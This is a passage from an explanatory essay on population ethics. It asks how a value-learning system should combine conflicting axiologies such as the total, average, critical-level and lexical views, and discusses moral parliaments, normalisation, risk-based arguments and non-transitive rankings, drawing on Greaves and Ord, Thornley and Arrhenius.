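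| Size of all four populations | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | Judgments contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 100 | 4.5 | 6 | 9 | Addition |
| 30 times as large | 129 | 91.5 | 122 | 183 | Addition and quality |
| 1,000 times as large | 1,099 | 3,001 | 4,002 | 6,003 | Quality |

At the original population sizes, the learner follows the average view. When the populations are a thousand times as large, it follows the total view, even though it gives that view almost no credence. It starts ranking World 4 above World 1 once the populations are about 19 times as large. Lowering the credence in the total view to one in a million doesn't prevent the switch, but raises the multiple at which it happens to about 194,000.

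This happens because total welfare grows with population size and average welfare doesn't. Greaves and Ord show that the same thing happens for a wide range of rival axiologies in the limit of large populations, however low the credence in the total view. They prove it for three types of choice: adding one person, benefiting people alive now at an increased risk of extinction, and making sacrifices now to settle other planets. Their rough estimates suggest that real populations could well be large enough for the effect to matter.

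The scale greatly affects how large the populations must be before the total view determines the ranking. If we instead match the views on the 200 billion people of World 4, each level of average welfare counts 200 times as much, and World 4 doesn't overtake World 1 until the populations are about 3,800 times as large.

If the learner also gives some credence to critical-level views, Greaves and Ord find that a critical-level view, rather than the total view, may determine how large populations are ranked. For example, a learner might have 1% credence in the total view, 1% in a critical-level view with a threshold of 10, and 98% in the average view. In very large populations the average view hardly affects the ranking, and the other two combine into a critical-level view with a threshold of 5, which ranks World 1 first. The two 1% credences can therefore determine the ranking, and a small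 change in either can reverse it.

Greaves and Ord acknowledge that some readers will see all this as a reason to reject the method, and they are somewhat sympathetic. They also leave out axiologies with gaps or cycles, because they don't know how to include every such view. A learner would have to solve that problem before it could combine expected values with a partial order.

### Parliaments and caps

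A moral parliament would limit the influence of unlikely views. Each axiology gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates vote or bargain. If the total view had one delegate in a hundred, it could no longer determine the result just because the populations were large.

But suppose the total view has 45 delegates, the average view 35, and the view that gives very good lives priority 20. World 2 beats World 1 by 65 votes to 35, World 4 beats World 2 by 80 to 20, and World 1 beats World 4 by 55 to 45. The parliament has reproduced the cycle. If it votes on two of these worlds and then puts the winner against the remaining one, the remaining one always wins, so whoever chooses the order of the votes decides the outcome.

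Bargaining might avoid this, since delegates could give way on matters they care less about. They would then need to measure how much each view has at stake. Eckersley objects that parliaments therefore contain a version of the exchange-rate problem, and that they don't escape the impossibility theorems.

Alternatively, the learner could limit the stakes by giving each axiology's best available option a value of 1 and its worst a value of 0, so that no view wins just because its values are larger numbers. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) discuss a related method in *Moral Uncertainty* called variance voting, which scales each theory's values to have the same spread.

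With 60% credence in the average view and 40% in the total view, World 1 scores 0.6 and World 4 scores 0.4 when they are the only options. Suppose there is also a third option, a world with only a million people, all at level −100. It is by far the worst of the three on both views, but it stretches the average view's scale, which raises World 4's score on that view from 0 to 0.515. World 1 now scores 0.67 overall and World 4 scores 0.71, so the learner switches to World 4 because of an option that nobody would choose.

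The learner can avoid this by not counting total welfare above a fixed cap. With a cap of 1,000 billion units, a 1% credence in the total view can never outweigh the average view's preference for World 1. But this replaces the total view with one on which further good lives eventually stop mattering, and the cap is another number the learner can't get from the person's judgments.

### Welfare levels with a break between them

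The other ways to avoid the contradiction dispute the theorem's assumptions. The equality judgment seems hard to resist partly because one can get from level 101 down to level 2 in small steps. Some philosophers think this is impossible because the scale has a break that no finite number of slight changes can cross.

Thornley's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* introduces the idea with a story by Roger Crisp. A soul waiting to be born can choose the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster, with mild, constant pleasure for as long as the soul likes. Each extra day makes the oyster's life slightly better, yet many people think no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's.

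A lexical view explains this by measuring each life with two numbers, one for higher goods, such as love and autonomy, and one for lower goods, such as physical pleasure. The lower goods matter only when two lives contain equal amounts of the higher ones. Lexical Totalism ranks populations by their total higher goods and uses their total lower goods to break ties.

Suppose each person at level 100 or 101 has one unit of higher goods, people at level 101 also have one unit of lower goods, and drab lives have only lower goods.

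| | Higher goods | Lower goods |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 1 billion | 0 |
| World 2 | 1 billion | 200 billion |
| World 3 | 0 | 400 billion |
| World 4 | 0 | 600 billion |

The order is 2, 1, 4, 3, so the lexical view keeps addition, dominance and quality but rejects equality. Thornley finds the equality condition much less compelling if there is a break in the scale. In that case, the condition implies that if enough oysters lived a hundred years instead of ninety-nine, this could make up for the loss of Haydn's life.

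But real choices involve risk, and Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2019), in *Population Ethics under Risk*, note that population ethics has largely ignored it. Thornley argues that risk brings the problem back, because probabilities can change in tiny steps even if welfare can't. His argument, applied to the equality judgment, goes like this:

1. Take one person at level 101 and increase her risk of falling to level 2 by one in a million. Raising some number of other people from level 1 to level 2 would surely make up for that.
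2. The same is true if she already faces some risk of falling.
3. After a million such steps, she is certain to be at level 2, and a very large number of people have risen from 1 to 2.
4. By transitivity, the result is at least as good as the starting point. Repeating this for everyone at level 101 gives the equality condition.

If one in a million seems too high, the risk can be smaller; Thornley uses 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If a coin had that chance of landing heads and someone had tossed it a million times per millisecond since the Big Bang, the chance of getting even one head would still be below 10⁻⁷³.

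A defender of the lexical view has to reject the first or second step, and say that no benefit to any number of drab lives could justify even this increase in one person's risk. A learner that followed this view would consider lower goods only to break exact ties in higher goods, which would almost never occur because almost any policy slightly changes somebody's chance of love or autonomy. To avoid a risk too small for any instrument to detect, it could leave 200 billion people at level 2 when it could have raised them to level 3.

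In his thesis, Thornley argues that lexical views must accept either an enormous difference in value between two nearly identical lives or very widespread incomparability. He doesn't think this makes them uniquely implausible, because views on which enough barely good lives can outweigh any population face a similar choice. This makes the argument from risk more important for a learner, since that argument applies to the decisions the learner will actually make.

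### Giving up transitivity

Thornley's argument, like the original theorem, depends on transitivity. Temkin and Rachels would give up transitivity, which lets the person keep all four judgments about pairs of worlds.

Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, replies that the problem comes back when somebody has to choose. He turns his conditions into claims about which choices are wrong. For the four worlds, the argument begins with an agent who can bring about any of them:

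1. Choosing World 3 is wrong, because World 4 is available and everyone is better off there.
2. If choosing World 3 is wrong, so is choosing World 2, by the choice version of the equality condition.
3. If choosing World 2 is wrong, so is choosing World 1, by the choice version of the addition condition.
4. If choosing World 1 is wrong, so is choosing World 4, by the choice version of the quality condition.

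Every available choice is then wrong, and this conclusion doesn't require transitivity or even a ranking of the worlds. Arrhenius thinks that an acceptable morality must always leave at least one option that isn't wrong. He proves a similar result for rankings, replacing transitivity with the weaker requirement that in any set of populations, at least one is not worse than any other.

Someone could accept that this is a moral dilemma in which every choice is wrong. That may be a defensible view of ethics, but it gives a learner no reason to pick one world over another. Someone could instead adopt a theory that doesn't cover choices that involve a cycle. Arrhenius objects that if we add a fifth world in which everyone has a terrible life, such a theory would not even imply that choosing the fifth world is wrong. A designer could fix this case by first removing any option that is worse than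 all the others, but the learner would still have to choose among the original four.

A better reply is to question the conditions about choice. What is permissible can depend on what else is available. In one of Parfit's examples, a woman may have a child with a mild handicap or no child, but if she could also have the same child without the handicap, it would be wrong to have the child with it. Arrhenius accepts this and words his conditions to hold whatever other options there are. In this form the dominance condition is convincing, but the quality condition is less so, because someone might think it wrong to choose World 1 only because World 2 is available, and deny that this makes it wrong to choose World 4.

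The person's answers about pairs don't show whether she accepts these stronger conditions. To find out, the learner would have to show her all four worlds together, which would also test Bruers's suggestion that people's preferences depend on the options available. If she then picks one world and stands by her answers about pairs, the learner can follow that choice when all four are available, but it can't use her answers about pairs to predict what she would pick from a different set.

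Without such an answer, a learner that gives up transitivity can keep all four judgments only until it has to act. She has judged some other world to be at least as good as whichever one the learner chooses, so it faces the same four-way choice as a learner looking for a consistent ranking.
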